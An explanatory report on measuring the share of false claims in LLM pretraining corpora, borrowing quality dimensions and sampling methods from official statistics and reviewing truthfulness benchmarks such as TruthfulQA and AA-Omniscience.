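# Auditing pretraining corpora for accuracy, and whether it makes language models more truthful

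## Background: web text, truthful models and statistical quality

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of words, mostly from public web pages. Some statements on those pages are false, and an accuracy audit is an attempt to find out how many and which ones. Auditors can borrow much of their method from statistical offices, which have long experience of judging the quality of large bodies of data. Whether a more accurate corpus makes a model more truthful is a separate question that is harder to answer.

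### From web pages to a corpus

AI companies tend to keep their corpus recipes secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from open projects. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented a corpus that they built at the company Hugging Face. At each stage they trained small models on competing versions of the data and compared their scores on standard tests. Five stages produced FineWeb, and most developers add a sixth:

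1. Crawling. The team took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007.
2. Text extraction. Software stripped out page code, menus and boilerplate and kept the running text. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but it contained so many leftover menus that models trained on it did worse.
3. First filtering. A blocklist removed adult sites, a classifier kept pages that were probably in English, and simple rules removed repetitive text. About 36 trillion tokens remained (a token is a word or a piece of one).
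4. Deduplication. The same text turns up on many sites. The team computed 112 numerical fingerprints from the five-word sequences in each document, divided them into 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight matched in any group. The settings aim at documents that are at least 75% alike. Keeping one copy from each cluster left 20 trillion tokens.
5. Second filtering. Further rules dropped documents in which few lines end in punctuation, many lines repeat, or most lines are shorter than 30 characters. This left 15 trillion tokens.
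6. Mixing. Developers usually combine web text with books, Wikipedia, research papers and code, and decide how heavily to weight each. FineWeb is web text only and stops short of this stage.

The team removed duplicates only within each snapshot. When it tried removing them across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained with no deduplication. In one old snapshot, the text that was kept was worse than the text that was removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Leaving duplicates across snapshots matters to an auditor because a page that stayed online for years can appear in the finished corpus dozens of times, along with any error on it.

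None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. The rules cover punctuation, line length and repetition. Penedo and colleagues also released a smaller set, FineWeb-Edu. A language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier fitted to those grades then kept pages that scored 3 or more, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. The grades rate educational value rather than accuracy, so a well-punctuated lesson that repeats a medical myth could pass every filter. In their survey *Factuality of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call manual filtering and editing of trillions of tokens impractical.

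### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the document. This calculation doesn't check the text against the outside world. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

The sentence "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" states a popular but false belief. If a corpus contains 100 passages that begin "If you crack your knuckles a lot", and 70 end with arthritis and 30 with something harmless, a model achieves the lowest average loss, 0.61 (with natural logarithms), by giving the false ending a probability of 0.7. A model that gave it a probability of 0.1, closer to the medical evidence, would have an average loss of 1.64. Training therefore pushes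 the model towards the myth, because the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" in *TruthfulQA* for false answers that are likely under the training text. Other errors occur because a model has failed to learn a task. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because its training text made that answer likely. Larger models should make fewer errors of this second kind but produce more imitative falsehoods, because they imitate the corpus more closely, including its errors.

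### Factuality, truthfulness and calibration

A misconception is a false belief that many people hold and write down, so a model can learn it by imitation. Factuality is how often a model's factual statements are correct. Truthfulness is how well a model avoids asserting falsehoods, including popular ones, so declining to answer counts as truthful. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can check it by grouping answers by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group.

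One example is enough to show how these properties differ. A model asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot might make five statements: the pop comes from gas in the joint, the fluid there is called synovial fluid, the same joint will not crack again for some minutes, the habit is common, and it leads to arthritis. The first four are correct, so the reply does fairly well on factuality, but it fails on truthfulness because it asserts the myth the question was about. A model that replies "I don't know" is perfectly truthful but uninformative. If the first model is 95% confident in the arthritis claim and in many other claims that turn out to be false, it is also badly calibrated.

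Language models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time when given only the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. In August 2026 the research group added an instruction against abstaining and retired the older scores. The test now measures what models know more cleanly, but it can no longer show much about their willingness to abstain.

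### TruthfulQA and why it is dated

For several years the usual test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out imitative falsehoods. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, to which they added 380 similar ones without trying them on the model.

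In the main version of TruthfulQA, a model writes its own answer and a person judges it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful, and a second score records whether the answer was informative. A GPT-3 model trained to do the judging matched the human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models that were not in its training data. In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, and the score is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total probability of all the answers. A simpler variant, MC1, has one correct option per question and counts a success if the model assigns that option the highest probability.

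On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the best model in 2021 answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. The human figure comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, so most of its truthful answers were uninformative.

TruthfulQA became famous for finding that larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a bland remark about glass and reflection, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. The selection of questions may have biased this result, since the test excluded questions that the largest GPT-3 model handled well. But the trend also appeared in model families that were not used to select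 questions, and larger models did better on control questions that had the same wording pattern but no misconception. Imitation of human misconceptions remains the more likely explanation for most of the effect.

That trend no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often scored highest. Scores seemed to rise with size even among models that had only been pretrained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human level. The paper attributes part of the change to post-training, the later stage in which developers use human feedback and other methods to shape a model's behaviour. A high score today is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the corpus.

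In the multiple-choice format, evaluators had begun showing models all the options at once. Several wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so a model could score well by picking the odd one out. A revised version offers only one true and one false answer, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that their wording still helps reveal which is true. A classifier using six features of the answer text, such as its length, its hedging and the number of negations, picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, where guessing gives 50%. Most of that accuracy came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false answers. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. Even so, a change in training data that only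 made a model more likely to say "no" could raise its score without correcting any misconception.

Recent TruthfulQA scores are patchy. In May 2026, the aggregator Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* listed the open model Qwen3-235B at 81.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 79.7. LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* covers mainly small or older models. As of September, the classifier that was never shown a question would have outscored 16 of its 18 models.

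### The tests that replaced it

The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports other tests of factuality. One, the HHEM leaderboard, counts the false details that models add when they summarise a news article, which has little to do with what they learned in pretraining. Another, AA-Omniscience, tests that knowledge more directly, with 6,000 questions in six fields including law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) objected that many tests encourage guessing, so they designed theirs to subtract points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

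In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, on a scale from −100 to 100. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. So it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it failed to get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 4%. In the spring, Stanford HAI had found rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that had become too easy.

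Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, averages scores on four kinds of task. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a best overall score of 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% on questions that models answer from memory. With a search engine, the gap shrank, with scores of 83.8% and 73.2%. Search can supply facts that a model failed to learn, so an experiment on the effects of a corpus needs the memory score.

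These tests are harder to saturate than TruthfulQA and treat guessing more sensibly, but none is built around popular misconceptions. A model that has learned every common myth in its corpus could still do well on obscure questions about law and software. Researchers who want to know whether a cleaner corpus removes myths therefore still have reason to use TruthfulQA, despite its weaknesses.

### Quality in official statistics

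Statistical offices judge their output on several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, timeliness and comparability over time. An unemployment figure can be very accurate but published two years late, when nobody can act on it, or published on time but based on a new definition, so that it can't be compared with last year's. A single quality grade would hide these differences, and improving one dimension often makes another worse.

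In Europe the common framework is the European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005 and last changed in 2017. It is a set of rules that the statistical authorities impose on themselves, and its purpose is public trust in their figures. Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2020), a guide from France's statistical office, lists its 16 principles in three groups: the institutions, the processes and the output. Five principles concern the output:

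- Relevance: the statistics meet the needs of the people who use them.
- Accuracy and reliability: the figures reflect reality closely and consistently.
- Timeliness and punctuality: they appear soon after the period they describe, and on the announced date.
- Coherence and comparability: they agree with one another and allow comparison over time and between places.
- Accessibility and clarity: users can find them, understand them and see how the office produced them.

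*Maximising Impact*, a plain-language account of these five principles from Lithuania's State Data Agency, adds under accuracy that offices should keep errors small and report them openly. The duty to report errors carries over most directly to a web corpus, which nobody expects to be free of error. Each of the other principles also has a counterpart in a web corpus. Timeliness, for instance, corresponds to the age of the pages.

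Applying the principle of accuracy to pretraining text raises two questions. The first is whether an auditor can measure accuracy by breaking documents into atomic claims (single statements that are true or false on their own) and estimating what share of the checkable ones is false. The second is whether removing, down-weighting or labelling text based on the audit makes the trained model more factual, better calibrated or less prone to repeat misconceptions. Answering one question does not answer the other. FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, although nobody had checked the dataset's claims. An audit could also find thousands of false sentences whose removal changes nothing, because the model learns the same falsehoods from the remaining text.

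## Turning statistical quality dimensions into corpus measurements

Article 12 of the EU regulation on European statistics defines each quality dimension that statistical offices work to (EUR-Lex, 2015). The drafters had figures such as an unemployment rate in mind, so an auditor has to translate each definition before applying it to a collection of web pages. Schenk and Kern (2024) did this kind of translation in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*. They asked what each dimension in a similar list meant for the fairness of algorithms, and argued that fairness should become a dimension in its own right.

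The table shortens the legal definitions and pairs each with an indicator that a small team could compute for a corpus.

| Dimension | Legal definition, shortened | Indicator for a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far statistics meet users' current and potential needs | Share of sampled user questions that at least three separate documents answer |
| Accuracy | Closeness of estimates to the unknown true values | Claim error rate: false claims as a share of checkable claims |
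| Timeliness | Time between an event and the availability of information about it | Median age of documents at a stated cutoff date |
| Punctuality | Delay between the target date and the actual release | Gap between the stated cutoff and the month in which the text thins out |
| Coherence | How reliably users can combine the data | Share of passage pairs on the same question that contradict each other |
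| Comparability | Effect of different concepts, tools and procedures on comparisons across places, fields or time | Difference between two verifiers' error rates on the same claims |
| Accessibility and clarity | Conditions under which users can obtain, use and interpret the data | Share of tokens with a recorded source, date and filtering history |

### What carries over and what doesn't

Statistical offices judge relevance largely by asking their users. Eurostat's *Quality Assurance Framework* (2011), a list of methods for meeting the European Statistics Code of Practice, includes satisfaction surveys, download counts and a list of unmet needs. A corpus auditor could take 1,000 questions that people have put to a chatbot, search the corpus for passages that answer each one, remove duplicates, and report the share of questions with at least three answers left. (Three is arbitrary, so the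 auditor should fix the number beforehand.) Developers can't consult users in the same way, because they assemble a corpus before most of the model's users have asked anything, whereas a statistical office knows roughly who uses its inflation figures. Developers tend to judge a corpus by models' test scores instead, as Hugging Face did with FineWeb, so they are partly measuring its relevance to the tests.

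In a corpus, accuracy becomes the claim error rate, which doesn't capture the size of each error. A statistical office that reports unemployment as 4.1% when the truth is 4.0% has made a small error. But a claim is usually marked just true or false, so a page that understates Mount Everest's height by nine metres counts as much as a page that claims bleach cures malaria. An auditor can partly correct for this by setting a tolerance for numbers and grading false claims by how much harm they could do. The Code pairs accuracy with reliability, and Eurostat recommends that offices publish the size and direction of their revisions. The equivalent for a corpus is the share of verdicts that change when someone repeats the audit.

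The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute distinguishes "currentness", which means that data are recent enough for their purpose, from "timeliness", which means that they arrive in time for use. Currentness matters more for a corpus, since months can pass between the last crawl and a model's release. Punctuality applies least well to a corpus, because nobody promises to publish a web page by a certain date. Developers do state a cutoff date for their data, but people go on writing about an event for years, so a corpus may cover the last months before its cutoff much less fully than the date suggests.

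Eurostat checks coherence arithmetically. Regional totals, for example, should add up to the national total. In a corpus, the nearest equivalent is a search for contradictions, which researchers have already tried on Wikipedia. The auditor collects passages that answer the same question and pairs them off. If one passage dates a battle to 1066 and the other to 1067, at least one is wrong, so the auditor can calculate a minimum error rate for the paired claims without outside evidence. If 4% of the pairs contradict each other and no claim is in two pairs, at least 2% of the paired claims are false. But some apparent contradictions are harmless, since laws differ between countries and scientists disagree. The search also misses a myth that every page repeats.

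Comparability mostly requires using the same measurement method over time. Eurostat expects a statistical office that changes its methods to identify and explain the resulting break in the series. An auditor who replaces one verifier with another also creates a break. If the old verifier finds 5% of a sample false and the new one finds 7% of the same sample false, two percentage points of any later rise come from the change of verifier. The auditor can measure this difference only by running both verifiers on the same claims.

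Accessibility and clarity depend on documentation and on letting outsiders inspect the data. Eurostat asks statistical offices to give researchers controlled access to individual records. A corpus developer may not be able to do the same, because removing names from a news article doesn't give the developer the right to republish it. Readers of an official table can also see its footnotes, whereas ordinary pretraining gives a model the text without the auditor's notes. People who later question the model see neither the text nor the notes.

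### The missing target

A statistic estimates a defined quantity. Before a statistical office interviews anyone, it decides who counts as unemployed, in which week and in which population. Salgado and Oancea (2020), in *On new data sources for the production of official statistics*, call such definitions "statistical metadata" and argue that digital data lack them because the data come from services unrelated to statistics. Web text is an even clearer case than the sources they discuss, such as phone and payment records, because people write web pages to sell things, win arguments, pass on news or amuse one another. A corpus contains statements about millions of different matters, so there is no single true value to compare it with.

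This is the main obstacle to borrowing from official statistics, and the auditor can get around it by defining a target after the fact. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) retells an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that helps in choosing that target. A machine makes bolts, and its owner packs them in boxes of 100. The owner might ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective. That number is fixed, and the owner could find it by inspecting all 100. The owner might also ask how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. This question covers bolts that do not exist yet, so answering it requires assumptions about chance.

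A named version of a corpus has a fixed claim error rate, even if nobody will ever check every claim. Predicting what next year's crawl will contain is a different problem, because it depends on the process that produces the crawls. Whether a model trained on the corpus will be truthful is a third, separate question.

### Which statements count

Before anyone can count false claims, the auditor needs rules about which statements to judge. A workable principle is to judge what a document asserts, in its own context and as of its own date. It settles the awkward cases as follows:

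- Fiction: A novel that puts Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street asserts nothing about London, so the auditor leaves it out. An encyclopedia entry on where Holmes lives in the stories makes a checkable claim about the stories, and it counts. Satire goes with fiction if the page makes clear that it is satire.
- Opinion: "The tax is unfair" stays out. "The tax is unfair because it raised food prices by a third" contains a claim about prices, and that part counts.
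- Quotation: "The minister said that crime had doubled" is true if she said it. The claim about crime counts only if the article endorses it.
- Debunking: "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" asserts that it doesn't, so the auditor counts a true claim.
- True when written: "Britain is a member of the European Union" counts as true on a page from 2012, with a separate mark to show that it is out of date.

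The last rule covers changes in the world, not changes in what people know. A claim from the 1990s that humans have 100,000 genes counts as false because it was wrong when it was written, even though many biologists then believed something similar. The author may be blameless, but the audit measures only the accuracy of the text.

These rules are better suited to judging whether documents are accurate than to studying what a model learns, because the training loss covers every token, including those inside novels and quotations. The auditor should therefore keep a separate count of false statements that documents mention without asserting. Combining the two counts would make a medical site that refutes 50 myths look worse than one that promotes 10.

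### How weighting changes the rate

The claim error rate also depends on how much weight each claim gets, and different weights can give very different rates for the same text. If *f* is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, and *w* is the claim's weight, the rate is Σ*wf* / Σ*w*, summed over all checkable claims.

Suppose that 90% of the claims in a corpus come from web pages and 10% from reference works, and that 6% of the web claims and 1% of the reference claims are false. If every claim is counted once, the error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 1% = 5.5%. But developers often repeat text that they consider good. If the model sees the reference works five times during training and the web pages once, the weights become 0.9 and 0.5, and the error rate falls to (5.4 + 0.5) / 1.4, or about 4.2%, so a developer could report an improvement without removing any false claims.

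The choice between counting claims and counting documents can matter even more. Suppose a corpus contains nine short posts that make one claim each, three of them false, and one long article that makes 91 claims, one of them false. Four of the 100 claims are false, a rate of 4%, but averaging the ten documents' individual rates gives about 30%. An auditor who picks documents at random and checks one random claim in each is estimating the 30%, perhaps without realising it.

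The right weights depend on the audit's purpose. To describe what a model is trained on, the auditor should count each claim as often as it occurs in training, including duplicates and repeats. To describe how many different falsehoods are in circulation, the auditor should count each distinct claim once. Weighting claims by how often people ask about their topics would bring the error rate closer to what users encounter. Readers need to know the weighting to interpret an error rate.

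### Where errors enter an audit

Even with a clear target, the estimate can go wrong in several places, which survey researchers catalogue under the name total survey error. The approach assumes that data are "always designed, deliberately or unintentionally", in the words of *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), so every design decision is a possible source of error. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted the framework to data that people leave behind on web platforms. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) urge AI researchers to use survey methods too, chiefly when collecting data about what people want models to do.

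Coverage error occurs when the list from which the auditor draws documents doesn't match the target population. Crawlers miss pages that are behind logins or paywalls, block crawlers, or have no links pointing to them, and filters then remove more. These omissions are coverage errors if the auditor wants to generalise to the whole web, and a larger sample won't reduce them. They aren't errors in an audit of the finished corpus, because the missing pages aren't part of the target. Such an audit can still have coverage error if it samples only the web portion of a training set that also includes licensed books.

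Sampling error comes from checking some claims and not others. Sen and colleagues point out that researchers who study a platform can often obtain all of its data, and so hardly need to sample. An auditor may also have every document in a corpus, but can't check every claim. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so a narrow interval can be falsely reassuring.

Measurement error occurs when the verifier's verdict differs from the truth. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives an idea of how large this error can be with AI judges. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Safety ratings leave more room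 for judgement than factual claims do, so a factual audit may well have less measurement error. Adding judges would reduce this variance but would not correct a mistake they all make.

Processing error comes from handling the data. For example, text-extraction software that loses superscripts turns 10⁶ into 106. The auditor should count this as a false claim if it happened when developers built the corpus, because the model will be trained on "106", but not if the auditor's own software introduced the error. Splitting documents into atomic claims is especially risky, because dropping "It is a myth that" turns a true sentence into a false one.

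Puts and colleagues also list validity error, a mismatch between what a survey measures and the concept it is meant to measure. A page can mislead with only true statements, for instance by listing every side effect of a vaccine and none of its benefits. An audit of atomic claims would rate that page fully accurate.

A checkable claim for which the verifier finds no evidence is the audit counterpart of nonresponse in a survey. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a formula for the error that missing values cause in an average: ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ. Here *N* is the population size, *n* is the number of observed values, σ is the standard deviation of the values, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's value and the chance of observing it.

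Suppose the true error rate is 5.5%, the verifier reaches a verdict on half of the claims, and false claims are slightly less likely to get one, with a correlation of −0.05. The middle term is then 1 and σ is about 0.23, so the estimate is about 1.1 points too low, at 4.4%, whether there are a thousand verdicts or a billion.

Saidani and colleagues, statisticians whose objection Puts and colleagues discuss, argued that the survey framework's error types are hard to translate into machine learning. Puts and colleagues agree and add that the errors are also hard to quantify. A corpus audit can still measure several of them with little effort. The auditor can give 200 claims to a second, better verifier, compare 100 automatically extracted pages with the originals, and have a person split 50 documents into claims. These checks will show which step most needs work, though they won't produce a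 single figure for total error.

### Dating documents against a cutoff

Many claims are true only for a time, so an auditor needs to know how old each document is. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated this for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which contains 156 billion tokens of English text from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Web pages often lack a reliable date, so the team looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved a copy of each page in a random sample of a million. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011–2019, but a noticeable share was between 10 and 20 years old when Common Crawl collected it.

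Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the Archive had captured only about 65% of the addresses in C4, and that it sometimes captures a page many months after publication, which makes the page look newer than it is. A page can also look older than its text, for example when a site's front page has existed since 2005 but carries text from last week.

The date of the crawl is no substitute, since a crawler that visits in 2024 can pick up a page that nobody has touched since 2009. A practical procedure would be:

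1. State the cutoff, such as the last day of the last crawl.
2. Draw a random sample of documents with the same weighting as the claim error rate.
3. Take each document's date from its text or page code. If there is none, use the earliest archive capture, and record which method supplied the date.
4. Report the median age at the cutoff, the age that 10% of documents exceed, and the share with no date at all.
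5. Pick out claims that can expire, such as those about office-holders, prices, laws and sporting records, and check whether each was still true at the cutoff.

The fifth step is the most informative because age alone doesn't make a page stale. A page about Pythagoras's theorem from 2003 is still accurate. If 60 of 400 perishable claims were true when written but false at the cutoff, the auditor would report that 15% had expired. The auditor should report this figure separately from the claim error rate, because it makes sense to remove a false claim, but an expired one may only need a date.

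### Documenting what is in and what is out

Dodge and colleagues also used C4 to show what good corpus documentation looks like. They recommend describing where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed.

Google Patents contributed more tokens to the corpus than any other website, including Wikipedia and every newspaper. Of 175,000 randomly chosen pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India, despite its many millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since many sites use data centres abroad.

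The team examined the text itself and found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google Patents translates such documents by machine, though the machine-translated share may be smaller because some offices also accept translations from applicants. Some older patents had also passed through scanning software before translation. These steps can create false statements that no person wrote. The team also searched C4 for exact copies of test questions and found from under 2% to over 50% of the items, depending on the test. Anyone measuring a model's truthfulness should run the same search, because the model may have seen the answers.

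C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens that had passed the other filters. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of documents in what the team's language model classed as White-aligned English.

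A filter designed to remove obscenity had also removed medical pages. Nobody knows whether this made C4 more or less accurate, because nobody audited the claims in the kept and removed text. A simple check would be for the developer to log which rule removed each document, draw a few hundred documents from the kept and the removed text, and have the same verifier judge both sets. If the error rates are about the same, the filter doesn't select for accuracy. The developer has to plan this check before discarding the removed text, because the comparison is much harder afterward.

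### What current guidance and law require

Official guidance has started to turn words such as "accuracy" into measurements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a draft catalogue, QUAIDAL, and invited comments. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025) presents it as a way to translate the abstract requirements of EU law into concrete measures and metrics. According to heise online's *Data quality*, the catalogue maps ten quality criteria, including representativeness and diversity, to 143 metrics and methods.

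Japan AISI's non-binding guidebook comes closer to an accuracy audit. Its accuracy checks include whether the data match verified sources and whether the error rate stays within acceptable thresholds, which users set themselves. It treats credibility, the trustworthiness of a source, as a separate characteristic, measured by scoring sources rather than checking claims. One of its examples of poor credibility is "user-generated content without validation", a category that includes much of the web. In its general principles, however, Japan AISI advises readers to weigh quality against cost, to fit the data to their purpose, and to accept that errors will occur.

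Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes data quality a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but sets no maximum error rate. The standard depends on the system's intended purpose. That makes sense for a tool that screens applicants, but a general pretraining corpus has no single purpose to judge it against, and Article 10 doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such.

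The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices.

Technical standards may provide some of the detail. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes a planned European standard, prEN 18284, with metrics for the relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* covers a technical report whose intended readers include auditors and certification bodies.

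Developers of general-purpose models have a different duty under Article 53 of the AI Act. They must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers matters such as the main datasets and the most heavily crawled websites. This information would help an outside auditor spot coverage errors, but it only describes sources, so a developer can complete the template without checking whether any of the content is true.

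### Who decides what is true

An auditor who marks claims as false has an uncomfortable amount of authority, especially if developers delete text based on the verdicts. Statistical offices face a similar problem because governments care a great deal about unemployment and inflation figures, and an office that changed its definitions to please a minister would soon lose the public's trust. These offices guard against such pressure mainly through how they are organized and run, and much of that could apply to a corpus audit.

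The starting point is independence. Under the EU regulation, the head of a national statistical office has sole responsibility for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases, and may not take instructions from the government. The stated reasons for dismissing the head must not compromise that independence. According to Insee, an outside body, the European Statistical Governance Advisory Board, reviews every year how Eurostat follows the Code of Practice. A developer that audits its own corpus has an interest in a low error rate, so it could let an outside group choose the sample, verifier and publication date, and agree in advance that the results will be published whatever they are.

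The verifier should also be independent. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026), a protocol for statistical offices that use AI to develop new methods, ranks three levels of checking. A fresh session of the same AI system catches careless slips but shares the original's blind spots. A system from another company is better, and Tam treats it as the minimum. The strongest check comes from outside AI, either from a human reviewer or from data whose answer is already known. Independence matters because an error shared by the work and the check can cancel out, so that a faulty result passes. In a corpus audit, a verifier that learned a myth from web text may approve the same myth in the corpus, and a verifier from another company was probably trained on many of the same pages.

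The auditor should release the rules for what counts as a claim, the instructions to the verifier, and each verdict with its evidence, as far as copyright allows. People who distrust the auditor can then check the work. It would also help to count disputed claims separately. If 4% of claims are false and another 3% are disputed, readers can see that the error rate is between 4% and 7%, and they can recompute it with their own verdicts. Most checkable claims are about mundane facts such as dates, places and boiling points, so even the most heated disputes may barely change the error rate. They would matter far more if a developer used the verdicts to decide which documents to remove.

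Some verdicts will turn out to be wrong, so the auditor also needs a revision policy. Eurostat wants statistical offices to have a written policy, explain the timing and reasons for each revision, and use past revisions to improve the process. Biology textbooks listed 48 human chromosomes until 1956, when researchers counted 46. An audit in 1950 would have marked the correct number as false. With dated verdicts and a public record of changes, a later auditor could have found every affected claim and corrected the rate. If a developer had already deleted the pages with the correct number, revising the verdict alone would not have restored them.

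## Estimating the share of false claims by sampling

An auditor who has settled the target, the weighting and the rules about which statements count can estimate the claim error rate from a few thousand claims. The auditor selects documents at random and then checks a few claims in each, much as interviewers in a household survey visit randomly selected villages and then a few homes in each. Yansaneh discusses this design as stratified multistage sampling in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*.

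### The procedure

1. Define the frame. The frame is the list from which the auditor draws, such as every document in a named version of a corpus, with its length and source.
2. Stratify. The auditor divides the frame into groups that probably differ in accuracy, such as languages, subjects or kinds of site. If health pages contain 3% of all claims, the auditor can still take 20% of the sample from them to get a usable error rate for health, and then count them as 3% again when combining the groups.
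3. Draw documents. The auditor picks documents at random within each group. If every claim in the corpus should count once, a document with twice as much text needs about twice the chance of selection.
4. Extract atomic claims. A language model usually does this. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a five-step routine on chatbot answers. The model split each sentence into single statements, replaced pronouns with names, restored missing times and causes, added background that the statement took for granted, and checked that the result was concrete enough to verify.
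5. Discard uncheckable claims. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, filtered the statements in 14 fact-checking benchmarks and lost about 42% of them, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't reveal what "this" is. The auditor should publish the number of discarded claims, because a strict filter and a lenient one lead to different error rates. From the claims that remain, the auditor picks a fixed number per document at random, such as ten.
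6. Retrieve evidence. The auditor decides beforehand which sources count. Niwa and colleagues allowed 1,397 web domains, including government bodies, newspapers and listed companies, and collected up to ten pages per claim. They excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have given away the verdicts to the models under test. An auditor who only wants the truth can keep such sites, but must exclude the sampled document and its copies, which would otherwise confirm their own claims.
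7. Judge. The verifier labels each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, as of the document's date. A claim without support is not necessarily false. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests AI agents on financial research and checks their claims against the records of their work. If its auditors had counted every claim with no basis in those records as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of their flags would have been false alarms, because outside sources confirmed the claims.
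8. Adjudicate. People check the refuted claims and a random sample of the others. For Niwa and colleagues, three professional annotators judged every claim separately. A verdict with evidence outranked "not enough information", and a majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted".
9. Estimate. The auditor corrects each group's rate for the verifier's mistakes, multiplies it by the group's share of all claims, and adds up the results.
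10. Report. The auditor publishes the estimate with an interval, and gives the unverifiable share as a separate figure.

Human adjudication is also imperfect. When two more people relabelled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%, but the new annotators could see the deciding passage. Seo and colleagues re-examined 344 hard cases in which AI models had disagreed with a benchmark's label. Each case took about four minutes, and two annotators initially gave the same answers for only 52.4%. Many of those cases were ambiguous, which is another reason to count disputed claims separately.

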